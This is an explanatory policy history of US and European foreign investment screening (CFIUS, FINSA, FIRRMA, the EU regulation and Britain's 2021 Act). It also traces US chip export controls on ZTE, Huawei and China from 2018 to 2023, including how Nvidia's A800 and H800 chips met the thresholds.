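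The Exon-Florio amendment let the President stop a foreign takeover or order the buyer to sell if he found credible evidence that the foreign owner might act to harm national security and found that other laws were inadequate to deal with the threat. The courts could not review his decision. Reagan gave the job of investigating to CFIUS, which had 30 days to decide whether to investigate a deal and 45 days to do so. The President then had 15 days to decide. Companies did not have to report their deals, but if they didn't, the President could order a sale years later.

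President George H. W. Bush first used the power in February 1990, when he ordered CATIC, a Chinese state aerospace company, to sell MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. Officials were concerned that CATIC could use MAMCO to get technology it would otherwise need an export licence to buy. No president blocked another purchase until 2012.

In 1992 Thomson-CSF, a defence company controlled by the French state, tried to buy the missile business of the American company LTV. It withdrew its bid, and that October Congress amended the law as Senator Robert Byrd had proposed. The amended law, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2006), required officials to investigate a takeover by a buyer that a foreign government controlled if the purchase "could affect the national security". Investigations of other takeovers were optional. Officials could now also consider American technological leadership and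 the risk of military sales to countries that supported terrorism or were acquiring missiles or chemical weapons. The President had to report his decisions to Congress even when he allowed a deal.

### Unocal and Dubai Ports World

In June 2005 CNOOC, an oil company controlled by the Chinese state, offered $18.5 billion in cash for Unocal, a Californian oil company. Chevron had already agreed to buy Unocal for less. CNOOC itself filed a notice with CFIUS, as Energy News Bulletin's *US govt to examine CNOOC bid for Unocal* reported, but the administration would not begin a review until Unocal's board accepted the offer.

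On 30 June the House of Representatives voted 398 to 15 for a resolution urging President George W. Bush to review any agreement immediately. In the resolution, the House argued that CNOOC would acquire technology that the United States would not license for export to China. The House also voted 333 to 92 to stop the Treasury from spending money on approving the bid. A later amendment to an energy bill would have delayed the start of a review by more than four months, according to JURIST's *Congress aims to block Chinese oil takeover bid* (2005).

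Unocal's shareholders were due to vote on Chevron's offer on 10 August, so a delay was enough to defeat CNOOC's rival bid. CNOOC withdrew on 2 August, and CFIUS never ruled on whether Chinese ownership of Unocal was dangerous. The shareholders approved Chevron's bid, which had risen to $17.1 billion.

Six months later, CFIUS approved a deal that met strong opposition in Congress. Dubai Ports World, owned by the government of Dubai, was buying P&O, a British company that ran commercial operations at six American ports. Officials had studied the deal before the formal filing and cleared it within the 30-day review. Members of Congress said that the 1992 amendment required a 45-day investigation of any state-owned buyer. CFIUS replied that the law required one only if the buyer was state-controlled and the purchase could affect national security, and officials had concluded that this purchase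 could not.

The amendment's wording supported the committee's reading, but it also let officials skip an investigation by deciding in advance the question it was supposed to answer. On 8 March 2006 a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal, and the next day Dubai Ports World promised to give up the American operations. It sold them in December to a unit of the insurer AIG.

### What the 2007 law changed

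In late 2006, the Bush administration allowed Alcatel, a French telecommunications company, to buy its American rival Lucent on the unusual condition that CFIUS could reopen the case and withdraw its approval if the companies "materially fail to comply" with a security agreement. Business groups protested. Until then, companies had treated a clearance as final, which was a large part of why they filed voluntarily.

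Congress settled both disputes in the *Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007*, known as FINSA. The House passed the final text by 370 votes to 45, Bush signed it on 26 July, and it took effect on 24 October. For the first time CFIUS had a basis in statute, where before it had rested on an executive order. A case now went through these stages:

1. The companies file a notice, still voluntarily in most cases, or CFIUS opens a case itself. Once they have filed, they need the committee's consent to withdraw.
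2. The Treasury names a lead agency for the case. The Director of National Intelligence has 20 days to analyse the threat but has no vote on the outcome.
3. CFIUS reviews the deal for 30 days. National security now expressly includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the country.
4. A 45-day investigation follows if the review finds a threat that the companies have not removed, if a foreign government controls the buyer, or if a foreign buyer would gain control of critical infrastructure in a way that could harm security. The lead agency can also ask for one, with the committee's agreement.
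5. If CFIUS clears the deal, senior officials certify to Congress that no security concerns remain. An official confirmed by the Senate must sign after a review, and a department head or deputy after an investigation.
6. If CFIUS refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide, as before.

FINSA lets the Treasury and the lead agency skip the investigation of a state-owned buyer if they jointly decide that the deal will not harm national security. Only the heads of the two departments or their deputies can make that decision. Under this rule, CFIUS could still have cleared Dubai Ports World in 30 days, but two senior officials would have had to take responsibility for it. In 2006 the White House said that Bush had learned of the approval only afterwards.

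Companies regained some of the certainty they had lost in the Alcatel case. CFIUS could reopen a cleared deal only if the parties had given it false or incomplete information, or had intentionally committed a serious breach of a security agreement and no other remedy was available.

### A cycle, or an opening with exceptions?

Bauerle Danzman and Meunier divide the history of investment screening by its purpose. Governments dropped most of their economic tests as they opened their markets. National security reviews appeared sporadically in the late twentieth century and spread quickly only later. This division fits most rich countries well, but they date Canadian screening from 1985, when Canada loosened the screening it already had.

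Bauerle Danzman and Meunier's *If You Can't Beat Them, Join Them* also links each expansion of CFIUS to a new kind of investor: OPEC in the 1970s, Japan in the 1980s, Arab state funds after the September 2001 attacks, and later China. The 1992 amendment does not fit this pattern, because the buyer that prompted it came from France, an ally whose companies had long invested in the United States, and the objection was to state ownership.

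Other scholars see CFIUS as a way for free-traders to contain protectionism. The Treasury memorandum of 1975 and Reagan's success in removing "essential commerce" from the 1988 bill both support this view. But Congress still added powers in 1988, 1992 and 2007 and repealed none of the main ones, so American law did not alternate between tightening and loosening. Canada did reverse course in 1985, though it kept a smaller version of its economic test.

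Foreign investment policy up to 2007 is better described as a long opening with exceptions for security, but the exceptions grew. Harry Broadman worked on the 1988 trade bill as a Senate aide and later sat on CFIUS. In *National security regulation of foreign investment is globalization's new normal* (2022), he writes that reviews traditionally concentrated on defence and had extended to infrastructure by the early 2000s. FINSA covered infrastructure such as ports and power grids, which are also commercial businesses, so it brought back part of what Reagan's officials had kept out in 1988. France went further in 2005, when the government created a system for reviewing foreign investment after rumours that PepsiCo would bid for the dairy company Danone.

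## The return of investment screening, 2007 to 2022

Most rich countries had no general system for reviewing foreign takeovers when Congress passed FINSA in 2007, but most had one by 2022. In 2009 Canada added a national security test to its existing economic test, and Germany gave itself the power to block purchases by investors from outside Europe. Most of the others followed after 2016, a year in which Chinese buyers bid for several Western chip and robotics companies.

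### Counting the rules

UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, has counted changes in national investment rules since 1992. The table takes its figures up to 2009 from the 2010 edition of UNCTAD's yearly *World Investment Report*, those for 2010 to 2015 from the 2021 edition, and the rest from the 2026 edition.

| Year | Favourable | Restrictive | Year | Favourable | Restrictive | Year | Favourable | Restrictive |
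|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 77 | 0 | 2004 | 234 | 36 | 2016 | 103 | 24 |
| 1993 | 99 | 1 | 2005 | 162 | 41 | 2017 | 116 | 24 |
| 1994 | 108 | 2 | 2006 | 142 | 35 | 2018 | 82 | 30 |
| 1995 | 106 | 6 | 2007 | 74 | 24 | 2019 | 88 | 23 |
| 1996 | 98 | 16 | 2008 | 83 | 23 | 2020 | 83 | 55 |
| 1997 | 134 | 16 | 2009 | 71 | 31 | 2021 | 66 | 42 |
| 1998 | 136 | 9 | 2010 | 77 | 33 | 2022 | 123 | 52 |
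| 1999 | 130 | 9 | 2011 | 62 | 21 | 2023 | 123 | 44 |
| 2000 | 147 | 3 | 2012 | 65 | 21 | 2024 | 146 | 46 |
| 2001 | 193 | 14 | 2013 | 63 | 21 | 2025 | 167 | 62 |
| 2002 | 234 | 12 | 2014 | 52 | 12 | | | |
| 2003 | 218 | 24 | 2015 | 75 | 14 | | | |

The three parts are not fully consistent. For example, UNCTAD's 2010 edition lists 31 restrictive measures for 2009, while its 2021 edition lists 24. The 2021 edition also has a category of neutral measures, which the table leaves out. Shares are therefore safer to compare than totals. Restrictive measures made up 2 per cent of the total in 2000 and 30 per cent in 2009. Their share fell to 16 per cent in 2015, reached 40 per cent in 2020 and was 27 per cent in 2025.

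Governments have made more favourable changes than restrictive ones in every year, but a smaller share of the favourable changes now open a market. Liberalisation accounted for 43 per cent of them in 2016 and 14 per cent in 2025, when half were incentives such as tax breaks for factories. No developed country adopted a liberalising measure in 2025. The restrictive changes also vary, and include cuts to tax incentives and rules on hiring local workers. Security screening made up almost 40 per cent of the restrictive changes in 2025, all of it in developed countries.

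UNCTAD's *Investment policy trends* lists 17 countries with an investment screening system in 2014 and 41 in 2023. By 2025 there were 52. Researchers at the OECD found that since 2018 more than half of its 37 members had screened investment across several sectors or the whole economy, compared with less than a third a decade earlier. That finding is hard to reconcile with the estimate that fewer than one in six OECD countries screened investment in 2017, so the two sets of researchers must have used different definitions. The law firm Linklaters' *OECD Report* cites a later OECD finding that 80 per cent of 61 economies, or about 49, had screening systems, which is higher than UNCTAD's count for 2023.

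UNCTAD's yearly totals count a major law and a small amendment equally, and they don't measure how strictly officials apply the rules. UNCTAD collected recent figures on that from 22 countries, which had screened 9,503 investments and rejected 60. Moldova accounted for 50 of the rejections because it reviews investments that foreigners already own. The other 21 countries rejected about one investment in a thousand. Officials attached conditions to another 221 investments. No one knows how many investors stayed away because they expected trouble with screening.

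### Three chip deals

The German company Aixtron makes machines that deposit very thin layers of material on wafers. Its customers use them to produce LEDs and gallium nitride chips, which can be used in radar. In May 2016 a Chinese fund, Fujian Grand Chip, offered about €670 million for the company. The German economy ministry cleared the bid in September but withdrew its approval in October, citing new security information. German newspapers reported that the information came from American intelligence.

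On 2 December President Barack Obama prohibited the fund from buying Aixtron's American business because its technology had military uses. He had no power over the sale of the German parent, but the bid depended on American approval, and it lapsed within a week. Earlier that year, Germany had allowed the Chinese appliance maker Midea to buy KUKA, a leading maker of industrial robots. According to *Naïve no more* (Bauerle Danzman and Meunier, 2023), the two cases led the German government to strengthen its screening rules.

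In the second case, Canyon Bridge, a new California-based private equity firm with money from the Chinese state, agreed in November 2016 to pay $1.3 billion for Lattice Semiconductor. Lattice, based in Oregon, makes chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. The companies filed with CFIUS three times as the deadlines ran out. President Trump blocked the deal on 13 September 2017. The White House cited the Chinese government's role in the purchase, the possible transfer of intellectual property and the American government's use of Lattice products.

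Nine days later Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics chips, for £550 million. Imagination arranged to sell its American unit separately, which avoided a CFIUS review, and the British government did not intervene.

In 2018 Trump blocked a takeover by a company that was not Chinese. Broadcom, a chipmaker, had its legal headquarters in Singapore and was preparing to move them to the United States when it made a hostile bid for Qualcomm, the leading American designer of mobile phone chips. Its final offer was $117 billion. Qualcomm's board refused it, so Broadcom asked the shareholders to elect new directors. CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone the vote, and Trump prohibited the takeover on 12 March, although the companies had never signed an agreement.

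The Treasury had explained its concerns in a letter a week earlier. It expected Broadcom to cut Qualcomm's research spending to raise short-term profits, which would give Chinese companies, above all Huawei, an opening to dominate 5G mobile technology. Officials had worried in the Aixtron and Lattice cases that the buyer would acquire sensitive technology, but now they worried that the United States would fall behind. This concern is close to the economic argument that Reagan's officials had kept out of the law in 1988.

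### What FIRRMA added

The President could already block takeovers, but CFIUS had no authority over an investor who bought a small stake without gaining control. In a study for the Defense Department, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh estimated that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of American venture capital deals between 2015 and 2017. An investor with a tenth of a start-up's shares and a seat on its board could learn a lot about its technology.

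Congress responded with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which extended CFIUS's powers. Trump signed it on 13 August 2018 as part of the same defence bill as the Export Control Reform Act. An early draft would have covered some American investments abroad, but Congress dropped that clause.

- **Minority stakes.** CFIUS can review a stake of any size in an American business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must gain at least one of three things: access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. A purely passive investment remains exempt.
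- **Critical technologies.** The definition includes weapons and many items on the export control lists. It also covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department adds to those lists.
- **Compulsory filings.** An investor with substantial backing from a foreign government must file before buying a large stake in one of these businesses. FIRRMA also allowed CFIUS to require filings for critical technologies. It began in November 2018 with a list of 27 industries, including chipmaking. In October 2020 it replaced the list with the test of whether the technology would need an export licence to go to the investor.
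- **Property and procedure.** CFIUS gained authority over purchases and leases of land near ports and military sites. The first review grew from 30 to 45 days, and companies could submit a short declaration instead of a full notice.

A Chinese fund that bought 8 per cent of an American designer of AI chips and received an observer's seat on its board would not control the company, so before FIRRMA, CFIUS probably could not have reviewed the deal. It now can if the designer has critical technology. If the fund received no information or rights beyond its shares, the deal would still be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

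Congress kept the committee's basic purpose. IISD's *The return of investment screening as a policy tool* notes that FIRRMA repeats that CFIUS should not consider "issues of national interest absent a national security nexus". But the law widened the meaning of national security, most clearly by including personal data. In 2019 CFIUS told the Chinese company Kunlun to sell Grindr, a dating app for gay men that held its users' locations and HIV status.

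### The EU regulation of 2019

In February 2017 the French, German and Italian governments asked the European Commission to draft a law on investment screening. Many other member states were indifferent or opposed. Some relied on foreign investment for growth, and others had turned to Chinese investment after the euro crisis. The EU also faced a constitutional limit, since it makes trade and investment policy but leaves national security to its member states.

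The resulting regulation, which the EU adopted in March 2019 and applied from 11 October 2020, sets up a system for sharing information. A member state that reviews an investment must notify the Commission and the other members, which normally have 35 days to respond, or longer if they ask for more information. Other governments can send comments, and the Commission can issue an opinion if the deal may affect security in more than one country or if the Commission has relevant information. The reviewing government must take these into account, but it alone decides whether to allow the deal. The Commission can also comment on an investment that no member has screened, up to 15 months after completion.

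The EU regulation does not require members to screen investment. Those that do must publish their rules, treat investors from all non-EU countries alike and let them challenge decisions in court. The regulation also suggests risks for governments to consider, including effects on AI, semiconductors, robotics and the media.

In 2021 the Commission received 414 notifications. It examined 11 per cent of them closely and issued an opinion on fewer than 3 per cent. The investors came mainly from the United States, Britain, China, the Cayman Islands and Canada.

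The EU regulation did more to spread national screening. Even a country without a screening system had to set up a contact point and report on foreign investment, so it was already doing some of the administrative work that screening requires. In 2007, eight EU members had some form of screening, and several of them screened only one kind of business, such as defence manufacturers in Denmark. By 2021, after Britain had left, 18 of the 27 members had a system. Many governments have also lowered their thresholds and now review purchases of 10 to 20 per cent of a company, where 25 to 50 per cent used to be more common.

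### The pandemic and Britain's 2021 Act

Share prices fell sharply in March 2020, and governments feared that foreigners would buy weakened companies cheaply. The Commission advised EU members to look closely at purchases of hospitals, medical laboratories and undervalued businesses in any sector. Australia lowered its review threshold to zero, so even the smallest purchase of a covered type needed approval. Italy began to screen buyers from other EU countries and kept this power after the emergency, although it was meant to be temporary. IISD found no clear evidence that any government had blocked an investment for pandemic-related reasons.

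UNCTAD (2021) wrote in February that the surge in restrictions was mainly a response to the pandemic and did not necessarily mean a lasting change. In its World Investment Report later that year, it also described the surge as part of a trend that went back to the financial crisis, and later figures support this view. Governments adopted an average of 25 restrictive measures a year from 2016 to 2019 and 49 a year from 2021 to 2025. According to Bauerle Danzman and Meunier, officials in many countries had been working on new rules before 2020, and the pandemic gave them an opportunity to pass those rules.

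Britain had long relied on its competition law, which let ministers intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the companies were large enough. It lowered the size threshold for companies in military goods, computing hardware and quantum technology from 2018, and for those in AI in 2020. The National Security and Investment Act, which became law in April 2021 and took effect on 4 January 2022, moved national security screening into a separate system.

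Buyers, including British ones, must now notify the government before acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas, one of which is AI. After companies complained that the first draft's definition of AI would cover almost any software business, the government limited it to advanced robotics, cyber security, and identifying people, objects or events. Chip designers and manufacturers mostly fall under computing hardware and advanced materials. A deal that closes without the required approval is legally void.

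In other sectors filing is voluntary, but ministers can call in a deal for up to five years after it closes. They can also review purchases of land, equipment and intellectual property, even when no company is being sold. In July 2022 the government used the Act to block a transaction for the first time, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

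The Act also applied retroactively to deals completed from 12 November 2020. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, had taken full control of Britain's largest chip factory, Newport Wafer Fab in Wales, in July 2021. In November 2022 the government ordered it to sell at least 86 per cent. A week earlier, Germany had blocked the sale of a chip factory in Dortmund to a Swedish company that also had a Chinese owner. Neither factory made advanced chips.

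### Why screening spread

Bauerle Danzman and Meunier tested several explanations with a dataset they call PRISM, for Politics and Regulation of Investment Screening Mechanisms. It records who reviews investments in each country, in which sectors, and how large a stake must be to need approval. *Naïve no more* covers the EU's 28 members, including Britain, from 2007 to 2021, with up to 420 observations, one per country per year. It uses logistic regression to estimate how a characteristic of a country changed the odds that it had a screening system that year. The main models include one characteristic at a time.

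| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error | Significant at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending as a share of GDP | 103.22 | 49.57 | Yes |
| Border with Russia | 1.66 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Chinese investment, in millions of dollars | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Budget balance as a share of GDP | −0.00 | 0.05 | No |
| Investment abroad as a share of GDP | −0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Former Soviet state | −0.92 | 0.66 | No |
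| Member of China's Belt and Road Initiative | 0.10 | 0.45 | No |
| Member of China's forum with Eastern Europe | −0.35 | 0.59 | No |

The coefficients have different units, so their sizes are not comparable. For research spending, the estimated equation is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.83 + 103.22 × (research spending / GDP)

Here p is the probability that a country has a screening system. It comes to 31 per cent for a country that spends 1 per cent of its GDP on research, 56 per cent at 2 per cent and 78 per cent at 3 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to a sevenfold increase in the odds for each extra percentage point.

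The probability was 75 per cent for Russia's neighbours and 36 per cent for other members. But only five EU countries border Russia, and their early laws had little to do with technology. In 2007 Poland screened only real estate and airport deals, and Estonia's 2012 system covers land. These laws may well reflect fear of Russia, but they do little to explain why governments began to protect chipmakers.

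Bauerle Danzman and Meunier conclude that research spending and nearness to Russia matter more than Chinese investment, which they say has a small effect. Their results do not fully support this ranking. They measured Chinese investment in millions of dollars, so the effect of each additional million was bound to be tiny. On the same 420 observations, the model with Chinese investment fits the data better than the one with the Russian border (522 against 547.6 on BIC, a standard measure where lower is better). In further tests, countries with more Chinese investment changed their screening laws more often and covered more technology sectors.

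The link between Chinese investment and having a screening system is no longer significant when the researchers divide the investment by GDP. The link may partly reflect the size of Britain and Germany, which attracted the most Chinese money and already had screening in 2007. The researchers defend the undivided figure by arguing that voters and politicians react to the number and visibility of deals. Each model includes only one country characteristic, so research spending could equally stand in for something else, such as a country's wealth.

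The study is better at explaining which countries screened investment than when they tightened their rules. Research spending changes slowly and Russia's borders hardly change at all, so neither can account for the sudden increase in screening laws after 2016. Chinese purchases can explain it, and Bauerle Danzman and Meunier attribute the EU regulation directly to China's rise as an investor. Chinese investment in Europe fell after 2016, but governments needed years to legislate, and by then they were also responding to the technology dispute between the United States and China.

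The United States encouraged other countries to adopt similar screening. FIRRMA allowed CFIUS to exempt investors from some allied countries from parts of its rules, provided those countries had robust screening of their own. Britain received this status provisionally in 2020, before it passed its Act, and had to satisfy CFIUS to keep it. This gave Britain an incentive, but no EU member had received the exemption by 2022. Of the 11 current EU members that introduced screening between 2007 and 2021, six did so before 2019, so neither FIRRMA nor the EU regulation can explain most of the first laws. American pressure and the EU's example explain the later ones more convincingly. Countries without screening also had more to fear once their neighbours had it, because investors turned away by those neighbours might come to them instead.

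Critics attribute the new rules to protectionism. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier reply that governments designed screening to keep politics out of individual cases, and that EU members prohibited only about 1 per cent of the deals they formally screened in 2021. But officials can protect a domestic company without prohibiting a deal. In January 2021 the Canadian retailer Couche-Tard gave up its bid for the French supermarket chain Carrefour after the French government objected, citing food security. In April Hungary prohibited an Austrian insurer, VIG, from buying the Hungarian business of the Dutch company Aegon. The Commission ruled in February 2022 that the ban had broken EU law, but by then the Hungarian government had negotiated a share of the purchase for a state-owned fund.

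## Chip export controls tighten, 2018 to 2024

Investment screening could stop a Chinese company from buying an American chip designer, but not from buying the designer's chips. Until 2022 the United States restricted such sales mainly buyer by buyer. In February 2015, BIS put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List because it believed their supercomputers supported work on nuclear explosives. From 2018 it targeted two much larger customers, the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei.

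### The ZTE ban

ZTE, a maker of phones and network equipment based in Shenzhen, breached the American embargo on Iran for years by building telephone networks there with American parts. It also shipped equipment to North Korea. BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 but issued temporary licences that let trade continue. A year later ZTE accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, and BIS took it off the list. The settlement included a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended as long as ZTE kept to the agreement. A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry because it bars a company from any transaction in goods under the EAR and forbids others to take part in one with it.

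BIS activated its denial order against ZTE on 15 April 2018. ZTE had told officials that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but it had paid them full bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). The department said the order was "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions", although the United States and China were threatening each other with tariffs.

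ZTE could not make its products without parts from companies such as Qualcomm and Intel. By early May it had run out of these parts and halted its main operations, Fortune (2018) reported. On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", saying that China had lost too many jobs. Another Fortune (2018) article called the message a conciliatory move in the trade talks.

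In June the Commerce Department announced a new settlement. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its entire board and senior management, and agreed to keep a compliance team chosen by BIS in the company for ten years. It also had to put $400 million in escrow against future penalties, which took until July to arrange, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, less than three months after imposing it, but kept another suspended denial order in place for ten years.

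The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) described ZTE's terms as the harshest in any such case. They gave officials a way to check what ZTE told them. But Trump had justified the reversal by citing Chinese jobs and his work with Xi, which had nothing to do with whether ZTE obeyed the law. Other companies could reasonably conclude that an American export ban was open to negotiation.

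Senators from both parties objected. In June the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped the clause in July and only stopped federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment.

### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

The same defence bill contained the Export Control Reform Act, which has no end date. The previous export law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since kept the EAR in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

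The act directs the government to restrict exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security. It also lists protecting human rights among the foreign policy aims that controls may serve. As cautions, Congress required officials to consider the effect on the American economy and said that controls work best when other countries share them and less well when foreign companies sell the same product. BIS has relied on the first part of the act to justify its chip rules, and industry has cited the cautions to criticise them.

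Under the act, BIS can control goods, software and technology, and can restrict specific buyers and uses. It can also control the activities of Americans, who need a licence, for instance, to support certain foreign weapons programmes as individuals or companies, even if no American product is involved.

Congress also wanted controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", after the public had a chance to comment. In November 2018 BIS published 14 candidate categories, including AI, but it then moved slowly. In January 2020 it placed controls on one narrow kind of AI software, used to analyse satellite images. When it restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it bypassed the public comment procedure because it considered the matter too urgent to wait.

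### Huawei, from temporary licences to a wider ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, effective 16 May. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged the company with breaking American sanctions on Iran. BIS also listed 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States because it expected Huawei to use them to evade the restrictions, according to the Federal Register. Suppliers now needed a licence to send the listed companies anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

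Four days later BIS issued a temporary general licence, a permission that any company could use without applying. It let suppliers maintain existing Huawei networks and phones but not sell parts for new ones. Goodwin's *Huawei Temporary General License Modified, Extended 90 Days* (2019) describes it as a partial suspension of the listing. According to Converge Digest, the government said that small telephone companies in rural America that used Huawei equipment needed time to find other suppliers.

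The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the temporary general licence for Huawei transactions five times. It also tightened the listing during this period, and its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019) added another 46 Huawei affiliates that August. BIS's *Temporary General License* (2020) set the last expiry date, 13 August 2020. A narrower permanent authorisation then replaced the licence, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020).

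The listing had a larger gap, which let TSMC in Taiwan keep making the chips that Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed for its phones and network equipment. A product made abroad generally escaped American control if no more than 25 per cent of its value came from controlled American content, and these chips fell below that level. But TSMC made them with American machines and design software. On 15 May 2020 BIS changed the foreign direct product rule so that a foreign manufacturer using certain American technology or equipment needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei or its listed affiliates had designed. JD Supra names HiSilicon as one of the companies affected.

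Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, until BIS closed this route three months later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) announced the change on 17 August, along with restrictions on 38 more Huawei affiliates. The restrictions applied whether Huawei was the purchaser, the end user or only an intermediary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

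BIS still allowed some sales to Huawei under this rule. It promised case-by-case review of foreign-made products useful only for telephone networks older than 5G, and it let Qualcomm sell Huawei 4G phone chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, according to figures that a House committee released. A licence sets the maximum a company may sell, so actual sales were probably much lower. In May 2024 BIS revoked some of the licences, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm.

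### October 2022: a rule for all of China

Restricting exports to listed companies works only if officials know which buyers are dangerous. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that officials often could not know this in China. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so a chip sold to an internet company might end up in a weapons laboratory. BIS therefore began to control chips sold to China by their performance, regardless of the buyer.

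It started in private. In August 2022 BIS sent letters to Nvidia and its rival AMD requiring licences for their fastest AI chips. On 7 October it announced a general rule, which applied to a chip that met both of these tests:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and all its connections except those to volatile memory.
- Its total processing performance (TPP), as BIS later named the measure, was 4,800 or more.

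Exports of these chips to China now faced a presumption of denial. BIS also required licences for many goods going into Chinese supercomputers, and it extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

China could respond by making its own chips, so the same rule restricted supplies to its chip factories. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the limits covered factories that made logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres (nm) or below, DRAM memory at 18 nm or less, or NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories got case-by-case review. Americans also needed a licence to help such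 factories in China, even when the equipment was foreign, which affected the engineers who installed and repaired the machines.

Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". His colleague Thea Kendler also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Three weeks earlier, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. A rule against military use could succeed even if China's civilian AI companies flourished, but Sullivan's aim required holding back Chinese chipmaking as a whole. The factory controls fit his account better than Estevez and Kendler's.

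### How the A800 and H800 met the limits

The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia kept the computing speed of its A100 and H100 chips and slowed NVLink, the connection between chips, to 400 GB/s. It announced the first modified chip, the A800, in November 2022, and the H800 followed by March 2023.

The table uses commonly published values, in GB/s. PCIe is the standard connection between a chip and the rest of its server.

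| Chip | TPP | NVLink | PCIe | Total | Controlled in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 64 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 128 | 528 | No |

BIS included the connection speed because a company that trains a large AI model divides the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their results. These exchanges take 2.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s (900 / 400). If they took up 10 hours of a 100-hour job on H100s, they would take 22.5 hours on H800s, and the whole job would take 112.5 hours. If they took up 40 of the 100 hours, the job would take 150 hours on H800s. Engineers can reduce the loss by having chips calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

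Good engineering could therefore largely overcome the H800's slower connection. The chip also had more than three times the TPP of the A100, which Nvidia could no longer sell to China.

### The industry's objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule and answered them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Several commenters complained that the rule was too complex. One wrote that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales to be safe. Another estimated that it affected tens of millions of components and other items, each of which someone would have to check. BIS denied that the rule was so hard to follow but simplified parts of it. For example, it replaced a catch-all clause covering any product that met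 the chip limits with a list of specific product categories.

Companies also wanted BIS to consult them earlier and give them more time to prepare. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, and that Chinese buyers would have used a six-month delay to stockpile equipment and parts. This is a strong argument against long notice periods, but it does not address one commenter's complaint that officials seemed unready to answer questions about the rule.

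A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case publicly in May 2023, saying that China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones. The following month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, warned of a permanent loss of business. In July the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chipmakers, asked the government to hold off on further restrictions until it had studied the effects and coordinated with allies.

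BIS shared the worry about acting alone, and said that American leadership in technology was a matter of national security. The dispute was partly about time, because lost sales reduce what American companies can spend on research within a year or two, but nobody could say in 2023 how long Chinese designers would need to catch up. The companies also had a financial interest in their forecast. China, for example, had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

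### October 2023: TPP and performance density

By the time it answered the comments, BIS had concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. Its new rule, announced on 17 October 2023, removed the connection speed test, as National Law Review noted. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to subject a chip to controls, and the A800 and H800 both exceeded it. The rule was due to take effect a month later, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits applied to its data centre chips immediately.

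BIS added the limit on performance density to stop buyers from switching to larger numbers of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the three together would do the work of one A100. Each would have a third of the A100's die area, and so the same density of 6.0. That is just above the 5.92 limit for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so the smaller chips would be in the strictest category too.

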